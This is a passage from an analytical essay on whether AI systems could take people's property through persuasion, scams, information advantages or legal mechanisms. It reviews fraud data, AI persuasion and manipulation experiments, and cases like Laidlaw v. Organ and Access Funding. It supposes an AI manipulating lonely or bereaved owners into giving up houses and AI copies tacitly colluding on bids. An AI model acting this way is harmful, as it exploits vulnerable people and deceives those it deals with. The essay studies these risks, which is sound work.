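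Strangers have to gain a victim's trust without meeting in person. The FBI describes how criminals do this in cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans of all ages $7.2 billion in 2025. They make contact by text message, social media or a dating app and soon move the conversation to a private messaging service. There they often introduce the victim to a group of supposed industry insiders. The victim sends money to a fake trading platform, sees fake profits and is offered loans to invest more. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the criminals demand taxes and fees. Other criminals may later offer to recover the losses for another payment.

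Much of this resembles what the neighbour did, including the private channel and the gradual increase in the sums. According to the FBI, organised criminal groups in Southeast Asia run most of these scams, using trafficking victims as forced labour. If people working under duress can produce losses on this scale, the method presumably doesn't depend on unusual talent. (Whether AI systems do it better is a matter for experiments.)

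Other scams exploit caution rather than greed. A caller who claims to be from the victim's bank warns that criminals are about to empty her account and tells her to move the money somewhere safe. The FTC received many reports of people who then deposited their savings in Bitcoin machines. People who worry about losing money may be more likely to fall for this.

### How much depends on a failing mind?

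There is good evidence that people's handling of money deteriorates before anyone diagnoses dementia. *Financial Presentation of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias* (Nicholas et al., 2021) linked the medical claims and credit records of 81,364 older Americans who lived alone. People later diagnosed with dementia were already more likely than others to miss payments six years before diagnosis. Their credit scores were more likely to fall to a level lenders consider risky about two and a half years before diagnosis. Most people would have little to fear until late in life if persuaders succeeded mainly with those whose memory or judgment was failing.

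The differences were small. Six years before diagnosis, 7.7 percent of the people who would develop dementia were behind on a payment, compared with 7.3 percent of the others. Just after diagnosis, the figures were 7.9 and 6.9 percent. Missing a credit card payment also differs from giving money to a persuader, and most of these people may have just forgotten. Still, the study makes it harder to sort victims into impaired and unimpaired, because some people who seem competent when they sign a deed are probably in the early stages of decline.

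Lei Yu, Patricia Boyle and colleagues (2023) tested susceptibility more directly in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*. They posed as an invented government agency and contacted 644 members of a long-running study of ageing in the Chicago area by post, email and telephone. The participants' average age was about 85. About 68 percent did not respond, 15 percent responded but expressed doubts, and 16 percent went along without showing any scepticism. On average, the doubters did best on tests of cognition and financial knowledge, but some of the people at risk had no cognitive impairment.

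Nobody in that experiment lost any money, and some of the 16 percent would surely have stopped when asked to pay. But the approach was brief and impersonal, and someone who had months to befriend the same people might well have persuaded more of them.

Loneliness seems to matter too. In a national survey of about 4,400 older Americans, analysed by Peter Lichtenberg and colleagues (2013), 4.5 percent reported having been defrauded in the previous five years. Among those who were depressed and whose social needs were least well met, the figure was 14 percent. That group was small, and poor health or lack of money could explain part of the difference. Still, the finding fits the neighbour's method, which depends on being the only regular visitor.

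Age alone is a poor guide to who gets persuaded. In 2024, older people reported losing money to fraud at a lower rate than younger adults did, and about three quarters of their fraud reports to the FTC involved no loss. They may be better at recognising scams, or more willing to report failed ones. Those who did lose money tended to lose more than younger adults, with a median loss of $900 for people aged 60 and over and $1,650 for those aged 80 and over. Relatives, carers and other third parties filed about 16 percent of the reports for people aged 80 and over, and the median loss in those reports was $6,000. This figure may be higher because victims who need someone else to report for them are more impaired, or because families often don't report small losses.

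Losses among middle-aged people are the clearest evidence that persuasion works on people of sound mind. In 2025 the FBI received 9,856 complaints of cryptocurrency investment fraud from people in their fifties, who lost an average of about $140,000, and 10,750 from people in their forties, who lost an average of about $86,000. Dementia is rare at those ages, so it can explain only a few of these cases. People aged 60 and over lost an average of about $202,000. Some of that difference may reflect failing judgment, but older people also tend to have more savings to lose.

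Impairment and loneliness make people easier targets, but a persuader can also take a great deal from people who are neither impaired nor lonely. In most cases the FBI and FTC count, however, the persuader lied about who they were or where the money was going. A digital mind willing to lie could probably take large sums from healthy owners in the same way. The figures are a much weaker guide to what it could obtain by telling the truth, because no agency counts the gifts that competent people make after hearing only true statements. AARP's estimate of losses to people the victim knew may include some of these gifts, but it doesn't separate them from stolen cards and emptied accounts.

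## How persuasive are AI systems compared with people?

Experiments are a better guide to honest persuasion than fraud complaints, because researchers can randomly assign people to talk to an AI, a human persuader or neither, and compare what each group thinks and does afterwards.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments comparing AI systems with skilled humans. In them, 6,923 people held 18,978 typed conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funded the work.

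### AI against debaters and canvassers

Three of the experiments measured opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. People who talked to a persuasive AI moved about 13 points further towards the proposal than the control group did.

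Human persuaders moved people less:

| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Laypeople selected by a tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters lost to the AI despite their experience and preparation. All of them had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place.

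Coaching helped less than the table seems to show. The 4.1-point gap compares the coached debaters only with the AI systems in their own experiment, and measured the same way, the gap was 6.0 points before coaching. But the debaters' own effect on listeners rose by only about one point, which could be chance. In separate estimates of each person's effect, none of the 275 laypeople and debaters beat the AI's average.

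### Why the AI won

Before coaching, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI sent 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held some AI systems to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, the systems lost their lead over the coached debaters but still did as well as some of the best debaters in the world.

Writing faster let the AI make more checkable factual claims, about 37 per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Hackenburg and colleagues call this number claim density. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, they found that claim density accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

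This explanation is probably incomplete. The coached debaters made only four or five checkable claims per conversation, judging by the reported size of their improvement, yet they matched a slowed AI that made 12, so they must have had some other strength. Slowing the AI also changed several things at once, since listeners waited longer and had less to read.

Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and people who received a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think that their partner had made things up. A digital mind would therefore seem to lose little persuasiveness by being honest, as long as it had enough true claims to make. Such claims are easy to find for a government policy, but there may be fewer of them for persuading someone to give it their house.

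### From opinions to money

In the fourth experiment, participants talked for about ten minutes to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They could then give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, talking to the AI raised giving by 21.3 percent of the bonus, or about 21p, while talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 percent, or about 7p. The AI persuaded more people to give and got larger gifts from those who gave.

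The canvassers may have been at a disadvantage because they had to type and the researchers had disabled copying and pasting. This prevented them from pasting in AI-written text, but also from using the prepared answers that a professional might normally use.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether what changes opinions most also changes behaviour most. The study involved 14,779 British adults. AI systems tried to persuade them to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

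But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and instructions and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies, neither detectably different from zero. Giving people facts about the issue was one of the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The largest increase in signing, 23.7 points, came from letting the AI choose among all the strategies.

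This is weak evidence that no relationship exists. The comparisons used only fifteen and eight data points, and the eight strategies differed by only 7.5 points in their effect on signing, so the experiments could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Still, the result makes it risky to use opinion studies to predict what people will do with their property. In particular, claim density may help explain how an AI changes people's opinions but not how it gets them to donate.

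Opinions changed most among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose most among those who already did. If the same is true of larger gifts, a digital mind trying to acquire houses would do best to look for owners who already liked the idea of giving them away but had not done so, and it would not need to change their beliefs much.

### Five to ten months later

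In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 of them rated their policy proposals once more, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger than the humans', but it had shrunk by about 85 percent.

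People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither those who had talked to the AI nor those who had talked to a canvasser donated detectably more of it than the control group. The AI's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7 to 1.4 percent of the bonus (confidence interval −2.2 to 5.0), though a small lasting difference is possible.

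The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and people who answer a second survey may differ from those who don't. But in the opinion studies, people who had talked to an AI were about as likely to return as those who had talked to a human, and the AI's lead remained after several corrections for missing participants.

Nobody measured when in those months the effects faded. Other studies suggest that an AI's effects on people can last more than two weeks, though the effects they measured are not much like being persuaded to make a gift. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and the effect on 400 participants was just as large 14 days later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes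 in moral values that were still present after about two weeks, though only 47 people completed that study.

The fading of persuasion over time protects people's property less than their opinions. Someone who drifts back to her old view can simply act on it, but a deed that a widow signs while she is enthusiastic still stands after the enthusiasm wears off. Fading would protect her only if the transfer took long enough for her to change her mind before it was final.

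A digital mind could also talk to a person again before the effect faded. The experiments don't show whether repeated conversations would keep her persuaded, persuade her further, or start to annoy her.

### Experiments with scams

Researchers cannot steal from volunteers, so experiments on fraud use harmless substitutes. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) imitated the stage of a romance scam in which the criminal wins the victim's trust. For a week, 22 volunteers texted with two partners, one human and one AI, believing that both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. 46 percent (about ten people) did so for the AI and 18 percent (about four) for the human. The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages.

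With so few people, the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The two partners also recommended different apps. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, whereas real scammers may have had months of practice.

The same team interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds, many of them victims of trafficking. In one operation of about 300 people, 87 percent of the staff worked on the early stages, finding targets and befriending them, mostly by typing from scripts. The interviewees said that once a target trusted them, they handed the conversation to senior colleagues, who got the money. An AI that is good at befriending people could therefore replace much of the workforce, but the experiment did not test the stage at which targets hand over their savings.

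Two other experiments involved either a choice closer to the decision to pay or the people most at risk. In the Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024), over 2,000 Canadians divided an imaginary $10,000 among six investments. They put 22 percent more into scams with AI-enhanced marketing than into scams with conventional marketing. Reuters (2025) and a Harvard researcher, Fred Heiding, tested nine AI-written scam emails on 108 older volunteers, and about 11 percent clicked on a link. That test had no human-written emails for comparison, and many people who click would never send money.

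All of these experiments involved deception. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers tried to measure how much manipulation adds to an AI's influence. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, whereas rational persuasion gives the person facts and time to consider them. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, health or finance with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. They instructed some versions of the AI to manipulate, and gave others the same goal but told them not to deceive anyone.

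The AI changed both beliefs and behaviour, though the results varied by subject and country. Using manipulative techniques more often did not consistently make it more successful. A legal test of excessive persuasion that looks partly at tactics may therefore miss the most effective persuaders.

### How a house differs from a pound

Somebody who gives away a £1 bonus loses almost nothing, and has owned the money for only a few minutes. The money also goes to a famous charity, and the persuader gains nothing from the gift. A digital mind that asked to be given a house would be making a far less attractive request.

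The petition study gives a little evidence about larger stakes, because its bonuses ranged from £0.50 to £4. The AI raised donations by about 8p on average, and by about 12p when the bonus was £2 or £4. These sums are too small to predict how large the effect would be if a house were at stake.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how to split the prize with a malaria charity. Those who first discussed the decision with an AI chose to give £25.80 on average, those who discussed it with another person £28.30, and those who had no adviser £30.40. These differences could easily be due to chance, although participants found the AI's advice much more convincing than the human advice.

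That result shows that people can trust and admire an adviser without changing what they do with their money. Nobody had told this AI to persuade anyone, so the result isn't evidence that AI persuasion fails when £97 is involved.

An owner also usually has days or weeks before she signs the deed to her house, while people in the donation experiment chose as soon as the conversation ended. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to think of objections. But opinions formed without much thought tend to fade quickly, and the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the humans' did, so it isn't clear how much a pause to think would have helped.

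Participants in these experiments also faced the persuader alone, whereas an owner can usually ask a relative, a lawyer or another AI. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) compared seven AI systems with 1,201 people in the role of investment adviser and found that the AI systems warned of fraud more consistently. In the Ontario trial, a browser tool that flagged risky offers cut investment in scams by 31 percent, while general advice beforehand cut it by 10 percent. These kinds of help depend on recognising a fraud. A candid request for a gift has no impossible returns or fake licences, so an adviser would have to judge whether the owner was likely to regret giving it.

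A long relationship would probably help the persuader. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments talked to strangers, and the researchers caution that the AI's lead may not hold against someone the listener already trusts. The widow's niece might therefore be more persuasive than an unfamiliar AI. But the widow would also trust a digital mind that had managed her money for ten years, perhaps more than a niece who visits twice a year.

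The lottery study suggests one way such trust could grow. Maier and colleagues found that 87 percent of the AI advisers endorsed the participant's plan, compared with 47 percent of the human ones. Participants also regarded agreeable advisers as less manipulative. A persuader could agree with an owner for years and then make one large request. No experiment has lasted long enough to test this, and the closest is the week-long friendship with 22 volunteers.

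### Is there a limit to persuasion?

"Superhuman persuasion" can mean being better than the best human persuaders, or being able to persuade almost anyone of almost anything. An AI could meet the first standard without meeting the second, because listeners may still resist a persuader who is better than any human. Chess is different because the rival is also the person who has to be beaten, so a program that beats the world champion will beat everybody else.

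Hackenburg and colleagues' evidence supports the more modest meaning, but not the other one, for typed conversations between strangers. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24 and 34 percent for the groups of human persuaders. Slightly more than half of the opponents who talked to the AI still did not support the proposal, on questions where they lost nothing by changing their minds.

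The best reason to expect a limit on how persuasive AI can be is that people can take in only so much information. Going from 12 claims per conversation to 37 added about four points. If each tripling adds the same amount, another four points would take about 110 claims, or one every eight seconds for 14 minutes. The AI was already sending around 1,900 words per conversation, and few people could absorb three times as many.

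Skill also made little difference among humans. Before coaching, elite debaters moved listeners only 3.6 points further than people recruited at random. This suggests that listeners resist mostly because of what they already believe and want, and a more skilled persuader might not overcome much of that resistance. Persuasion can also backfire. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people discussed US defence spending with chatbots. Framing the subject in terms of particular values changed people's budget choices, but some people whose values conflicted with the framing became more attached to their original view.

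However, the experiments tested only a narrow range of methods. The AI systems had one short conversation with each person on a subject, in most cases with instructions to use a particular strategy. Developers could instead train a system on records of which conversations had worked. This possibility is one of the UK AI Security Institute's reasons for not releasing most of the transcripts. The limit on how much people can read also applies to a single conversation, not to years of them. It may not matter much for changing behaviour, since extra facts about the issue seemed to add little there.

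Owners could lose houses to AI systems even if there is a low limit on how persuasive those systems can be. Complaints to the FBI show that human scammers already take six-figure sums from thousands of older Americans a year, although they presumably fail with nearly everyone they approach. If a digital mind spoke to a million homeowners and persuaded 1 percent of them to hand over their houses, it would have 10,000 houses.

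A limit on average persuasiveness therefore seems likely, but it would mainly protect owners who were already hard to persuade. A patient persuader could choose whom to approach and wait for a bereavement or a family quarrel. Experiments are unlikely to show how many people would then agree to part with a house because, as Akbulut and colleagues note, research ethics rule out causing participants real harm.

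## Can a sale at the market price still strip an owner of wealth?

A buyer who knows much more than the owner can offer the going price for her best assets and leave her the rest, without lying and perhaps without persuading her of anything. This is adverse selection, in which a better-informed party accepts only the trades that favour it.

### How a fair price produces a loss

Suppose an owner has 100 small plots of land. Their true values range evenly from 0 to 200, but neither she nor the market can tell the good plots from the bad, so each has a market price of 100, the average. A buyer who knows the true values offers her 100 for every plot worth more than that. She accepts and sells 50 plots worth 150 each on average. She now has 5,000 in cash and plots worth 2,500. She started with 10,000, so she has lost 25 percent of her wealth, although every sale was at the market price.

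She may not notice for years. If the market still prices the remaining plots at 100 each, she still seems to have 10,000. If the price falls to 50 to reflect their lower quality, the buyer can then buy the better half of what is left. Repeating this until she had sold nearly everything would raise her total loss to about a third, with most of it coming from the first round.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, analysed the opposite case, in which sellers know more than buyers. In his model, the quality of used cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much. If the units are thousands of dollars and the going price is $1,000, only people whose cars are worth less than that to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. Lowering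 the price doesn't help, because the owners of the better remaining cars then withdraw them. No cars are sold, even though buyers value all of them more than their owners do.

Akerlof's buyers avoid a loss by refusing to buy, and the landowner could likewise refuse to sell if she realised how much the buyer knew. Whatever price she asked, the buyer would take only the plots worth more than that, so acceptance would mean she had asked too little.

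In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved a general version of this. They assume traders have already made every exchange that helps them share risk or meet their needs. If some of them then receive private information, the only remaining reason to trade is the hope of winning a bet against the other side. Each trader should therefore ask why the other is willing. If everyone reasons this way, and knows that everyone else does, nobody can gain from a trade.

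They illustrate this with a one-dollar bet between two people who have seen different evidence. Each person's own evidence gives a two-thirds chance of winning, so both would accept if they considered only that. But each can also work out which evidence would make the other refuse. Once both do this, they find that the bet goes ahead only when the odds are even, so anyone slightly averse to risk turns it down.

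Real owners are unlikely to reason this well. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that the theorem assumes every trader can calculate the equilibrium price, which removes the need to explain how prices form. A landowner who could do that calculation would be at little disadvantage.

### When does a second bidder help?

Suppose a second buyer also knows the true values. If one buyer offers 100 for a plot worth 180, the other can gain by offering 110, and each can gain by outbidding the other until the price is close to 180. If they bid like this for all 50 of the best plots, the owner gets nearly 7,500 for them instead of 5,000 and loses almost nothing. She doesn't need to know the plots' values, as long as she sells to the highest bidder.

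A rival bidder who knows less than the informed buyer does little to protect the owner. Suppose he knows only the average value of the plots and bids 120 for each. The informed buyer outbids him for every plot worth more than 120, so the rival wins only the others, which are worth 60 on average. Whatever he bids, the plots he wins are worth about half of what he pays, so a sensible rival would stay away. If one digital mind could value land far better than anybody else, the owner would therefore have little protection even in a market with many buyers.

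Informed buyers can also agree not to compete. If two of them take turns, each gets 25 of the best plots at 100, and the owner loses the same 2,500 as before. American antitrust law makes such bid rigging a crime, but prosecutors have to prove that the bidders agreed. Two copies of the same AI system might avoid bidding against each other without communicating, which would be harder to prosecute.

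The simplest way for a buyer to avoid competition is to make a private offer. If he approaches the owner before anyone else knows she might sell, and wants an answer within days, she never learns what others would have paid.

### What may a buyer keep secret?

The leading American case concerns 111 hogsheads (large barrels) of tobacco. Soon after sunrise on 19 February 1815, Hector Organ called on Francis Girault, a partner in the New Orleans firm of Peter Laidlaw & Co., to finish a deal they had discussed the evening before. Organ had just heard that American and British negotiators had signed a peace treaty. Girault had not heard this, and asked whether there was any news that might raise the price. The sellers' lawyer later said Organ stayed silent. The two men completed the sale for $7,544.69 that morning, at about the time a handbill made the news public. Tobacco prices rose by 30 to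 50 percent, the firm took the barrels back, and Organ sued.

In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), Chief Justice Marshall wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that Organ had no duty to share the news, because such a duty would be hard to limit "where the means of intelligence are equally accessible to both parties". But he said neither side may say or do anything to mislead the other. Marshall sent the case back for a new trial because a jury should have decided whether Organ had done so.

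Organ's lawyer argued that Girault could have learned the news too if he had been as diligent or lucky. That argument would not apply to a buyer who relied on analysis that no human could do. A seller might therefore argue that Marshall's reasoning does not cover such a buyer, though the same argument would threaten many trades by skilled human investors.

*Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts*, a 1978 paper by the legal scholar Anthony Kronman, defends a buyer's right to withhold information from the seller. A mining company will not pay to survey farmland if it must tell the farmer about any ore it finds before buying. Kronman would therefore let people keep information secret if they deliberately spent money or effort to acquire it, but not if they came across it by chance. The public benefits because the land is put to better use and prices come to reflect what the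 surveyors learned.

That benefit can be small compared with the buyer's profit. Organ's news was on a handbill within hours, so his head start did little for anyone else. If a digital mind can value a thousand plots for a few dollars, it hardly needs a profit of 2,500 to justify the effort. Its developers could reply that it was expensive to build, and that they would not have built it if they had to give its conclusions away.

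A buyer who is the owner's fiduciary has no right to stay silent. A trustee who buys from a beneficiary, for example, generally has to disclose everything relevant and pay a fair price. A digital mind that managed the widow's savings could not pick out her best assets for itself if the law treated it as her fiduciary, but one that had never advised her could.

American insider-trading law also depends mainly on duties of this kind. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), a printer had worked out the names of takeover targets from documents at his workplace and bought their shares. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because he owed the sellers no duty to speak. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Court held that a trader can be guilty if he misuses information entrusted to him. A buyer who simply drew better conclusions from public records would break neither rule.

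Courts can also refuse to enforce a contract that is unconscionable, usually because one side had no meaningful choice and the terms grossly favour the other. This is hard to argue about a sale at the market price, since the buyer can point to strangers who made the same deal.

### Lead-poisoned sellers in Baltimore

A structured settlement pays compensation for an injury in instalments, often over decades. In Baltimore, many people with such settlements had suffered brain damage from lead paint as children. The company Access Funding offered them cash for their future payments.

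*Consumer Protection Division v. Access Funding, LLC*, the Maryland Attorney General's 2016 complaint against the company, covers its deals with 100 people between 2013 and 2015. They gave up $32.6 million in future payments, with a present value of about $24.5 million, for at most $7.5 million. Most were between 18 and 26. Twin brothers who were 18 when the company first approached them sold forty years of payments, with a present value of about $1.3 million, for at most $302,256.

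The state's present values are higher than any price the sellers could have got, because the state discounted future payments at the rates the government uses, 1 to 3 percent a year in that period, while investors used 4 to 7 percent. For example, an 18-year-old identified as S.K. sold payments of $300 a month for 20 years, which the state valued at $56,344. An investment firm paid Access Funding $39,116 for them, and Access Funding paid S.K. $12,116. So about $17,000 of his apparent loss came from the state's choice of discount rate, and the other $27,000 was the company's margin.

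Unlike the landowner in the example, S.K. therefore sold for less than a third of the market price. Investors were willing to pay much more, but he dealt only with the company in between. Rival companies were also buying payments from the same people, but competition between buyers does little for a seller who cannot compare their offers. Access Funding's sales staff had instructions to call a rival's customers on the day a court reviewed their deal. The staff attracted sellers with restaurant meals, electronic gadgets and "bonuses" of $2,000 that were really loans, and the company still paid far less than investors did.

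Maryland law already required a judge to approve each sale and to find that the seller had received independent professional advice. In 155 of the 158 approved sales known to the state, Access Funding named the same lawyer, Charles Smith, as the adviser. The company said the sales were voluntary, fully disclosed and court-approved, according to the ABA Journal's *State AG sues companies that bought structured settlements from lead-paint victims*.

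The sellers later recovered little. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that a class-action settlement entitled them to about $750,000, roughly 4 percent of what the state said they had lost. An appeal court overturned the approval of that settlement because the settlement interfered with the enforcement powers of the state and the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), according to *class action settlement can't surrender state agency CFPB's rights to recover* (2019). The CFPB's own lawsuit produced even less, with the company, its principals and Smith agreeing in 2021 and 2022 to pay a total of $105,000, according to the agency's *Access Funding, LLC; Access Holding, LLC; Reliance Funding, LLC; Lee Jundanian*. According to Faith's *Access Funding, LLC, et al. v. Chrystal Linton, et al*, sellers and buyers were still arguing in late 2022 over whether an arbitrator could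 decide if an arbitration agreement existed between them.

Criminal prosecutors had more success. In November 2022 a Baltimore court convicted Smith, along with the company's former chief operating officer and its lawyer, of a theft scheme, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Former Access Funding Chief Operating Officer and Two Lawyers Convicted of Theft* (2022). The case covered 94 sellers, some of whom had received as little as 8 cents per dollar of present value. Smith had secretly taken kickbacks, and the defendants were responsible for false statements to judges about his advice. The announcement does not treat the low prices as a crime in themselves. A company that paid the same prices but sent sellers to an independent adviser and told the judge the truth might have committed no crime.

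Maryland has since made it harder for such a company to get a judge's approval. When the sales took place, a judge could approve a sale that was "necessary, reasonable, or appropriate". The later version of the law, in Justia's *2022 Maryland Statutes* (2022), requires all three. The judge must also find that the sale is in the seller's best interest and that its financial terms are fair, taking the discount rate into account.

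How much court review protects a seller depends on the judge. *The flawed system that allows companies to make millions off the injured*, a Washington Post investigation republished by NDTV, describes a burn survivor in Virginia with learning disabilities who sold payments with a present value of about $8.5 million for roughly $1.4 million. One judge handled nine of his deals and approved them all, in a courthouse the seller never visited.

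The Baltimore case is good evidence that court approval can fail and that sellers may never see a competitive market even when one exists. It is weaker evidence about healthy owners and honest buyers, because most of the sellers were young people with brain damage and the company's partners in the scheme lied.

### Family land that a stranger can have sold

Some owners of inherited land lose it even after refusing every offer. When an American dies without a will, several relatives may inherit the land as co-owners, each with a share of the whole property instead of a separate piece. Such land, known as heirs' property, is common among Black families in the rural South. Any co-owner can ask a court to partition it, which means dividing it up or, if that is impractical, selling it and splitting the money. Someone who buys one relative's share acquires the same right.

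Suppose eight cousins inherit 40 acres worth $200,000. A developer pays one of them, who lives in another state, $10,000 for his share and then asks a court for a partition. The court orders an auction. The other seven cousins want to keep the land but cannot raise the money to bid, and the developer wins with $80,000. The developer gets back an eighth of that as a co-owner, so the land has cost $80,000 in all, before legal fees. The seven cousins receive $10,000 each.

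Outsiders may bid at the public auction, so this is formally a market sale. But few people hear about it, and bidders must come up with cash quickly. The developer also knows the land and chose when to force the sale.

In 2010 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for US states, published the Uniform Partition of Heirs Property Act to deal with these sales. Many states have adopted it. Under the act, the court usually has the land appraised, and co-owners who did not ask for a sale can then buy out those who did at the appraised value. If they cannot, the court must consider dividing the land before ordering a sale. Any sale normally goes through a broker on the open market. In the example, the seven cousins could buy the developer's share for $25,000. If they could not afford that and the court could not fairly divide the land, a sale at full value would give them $25,000 each.

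Courts and officials have also forced owners out of property through sales of wards' homes and of land the US government had allotted to individual Native Americans.

### Can an owner simply refuse to trade?

One reply to the worry about adverse selection is that an owner who knows she is outmatched should not trade. Small investors already face firms with faster computers and better data, and many do reasonably well by buying a broad fund and holding it.

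Diversified holding can protect an owner from adverse selection. If the landowner puts her 100 plots in a fund and sells half of her units at the market price, she gives up half of every plot, good and bad, and receives 5,000 for assets worth 5,000. An informed buyer gains nothing, because the buyer cannot choose which plots to take.

Owning a fund does not fully protect an investor. A buyer can bid for one of the companies in it, and if the fund's managers and the company's other shareholders accept too low a price, the investor's stake is sold without the investor deciding anything. The best assets may never reach a public fund. And many people's main asset is a house, which they cannot easily exchange for a small share of ten thousand houses.

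Refusing to trade is also hard for someone who has to sell to live. Suppose the landowner has no wages and raises the 500 she needs each year by selling five plots at 100 each. If an informed buyer always chooses the best five, the first year's plots are worth about 975, so she gives up nearly twice what she receives. After ten years she has sold the same 50 plots as in the original example, with the same loss of 2,500. Milgrom and Stokey's theorem does not cover her, because they assume that nobody needs to trade for ordinary reasons such as paying for food.

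The Baltimore sellers were in her position. The CFPB alleged that Access Funding knew they needed money. Someone who needs money is better off selling part of a fund or living on its dividends, but an 18-year-old whose only wealth was a stream of future payments could do neither.

Even owners who don't need to sell can lose out by refusing every offer. Unequal information also prevents trades that would have benefited both sides, according to lecture notes from MIT. If a digital mind could make a field twice as productive, the field's owner might gain by selling or leasing it, but she would miss that chance if she never dealt with better-informed buyers. She would do better to invite rival bids or pay for an independent valuation, provided that the rivals and the valuer knew nearly as much as the buyer.

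### Is a bad bargain expropriation?

Expropriation ordinarily means taking property without the owner's agreement, which doesn't describe the landowner's sales. She agreed to each one, received the market price, and could have kept everything. If her loss counts as expropriation, so does every investor's profit from buying an undervalued share. *What did Maryland do to stop predatory settlement factoring*, from NSSTA, a trade body with an interest in structured settlements, makes a similar distinction. It attributes the problem in Baltimore to the conditions of sale, including poor advice and repeated solicitation of people with cognitive impairments, rather than to the discount itself.

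The case for using the word starts with her belief that she was exchanging an average plot for 100, when the buyer knew that hers was worth 150. The French jurist Robert-Joseph Pothier discussed a similar problem in a passage that the U.S. Supreme Court's reporter reprinted alongside *Laidlaw*. A merchant brings grain to Rhodes during a shortage, knowing that a fleet with more is close behind. He sells at the market price of 100 livres, but the grain will be worth only 20 in two days. Pothier doubted that the merchant could honestly regard this as an equal exchange just because 100 was the price that day, but he accepted that a court would not undo the sale.

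"Expropriation" seems right for the seven cousins, who refused to sell and lost the land anyway, and arguably for the Baltimore sellers, whose consent depended on sham advice. "Bad bargain" is more accurate for a sale at the market price by an owner who understood that she could refuse. A court can order the return of property taken by fraud, but it would usually find no legal wrong in the landowner's sales. If many people lost a quarter of their wealth through such sales, a government that wanted to prevent this would probably have to rely on taxes, disclosure rules or limits on selling.

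## Who decides that a person cannot manage their own affairs?

An owner who refuses to give away or sell anything can still lose control of her property if a court finds that she cannot manage it. Lawmakers have used three kinds of test for whether a person can manage her property. A status test depends on a characteristic of the person, such as being under eighteen or having a dementia diagnosis. An outcome test depends on whether her choices are unwise. A functional test depends on whether she can understand and weigh the information that a decision requires, whatever she then decides.

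### Status, outcome and function

Status tests are easy to apply and predictable. A bank doesn't have to examine a fourteen-year-old to know that it should not give her a mortgage. But these tests give the wrong result for people who are unusual for their group, and governments have abused them, as when US officials judged Native American landowners' competence partly by their fraction of Indian ancestry. Godwin (2020) argues in *Children's Capacities and Paternalism* that even the line between children and adults is harder to defend than most people assume. If adults may overrule a child to spare her the results of a bad choice, it is not obvious why they may not do the same to another adult who faces the same results. That argument could support either more freedom for children or less for adults.

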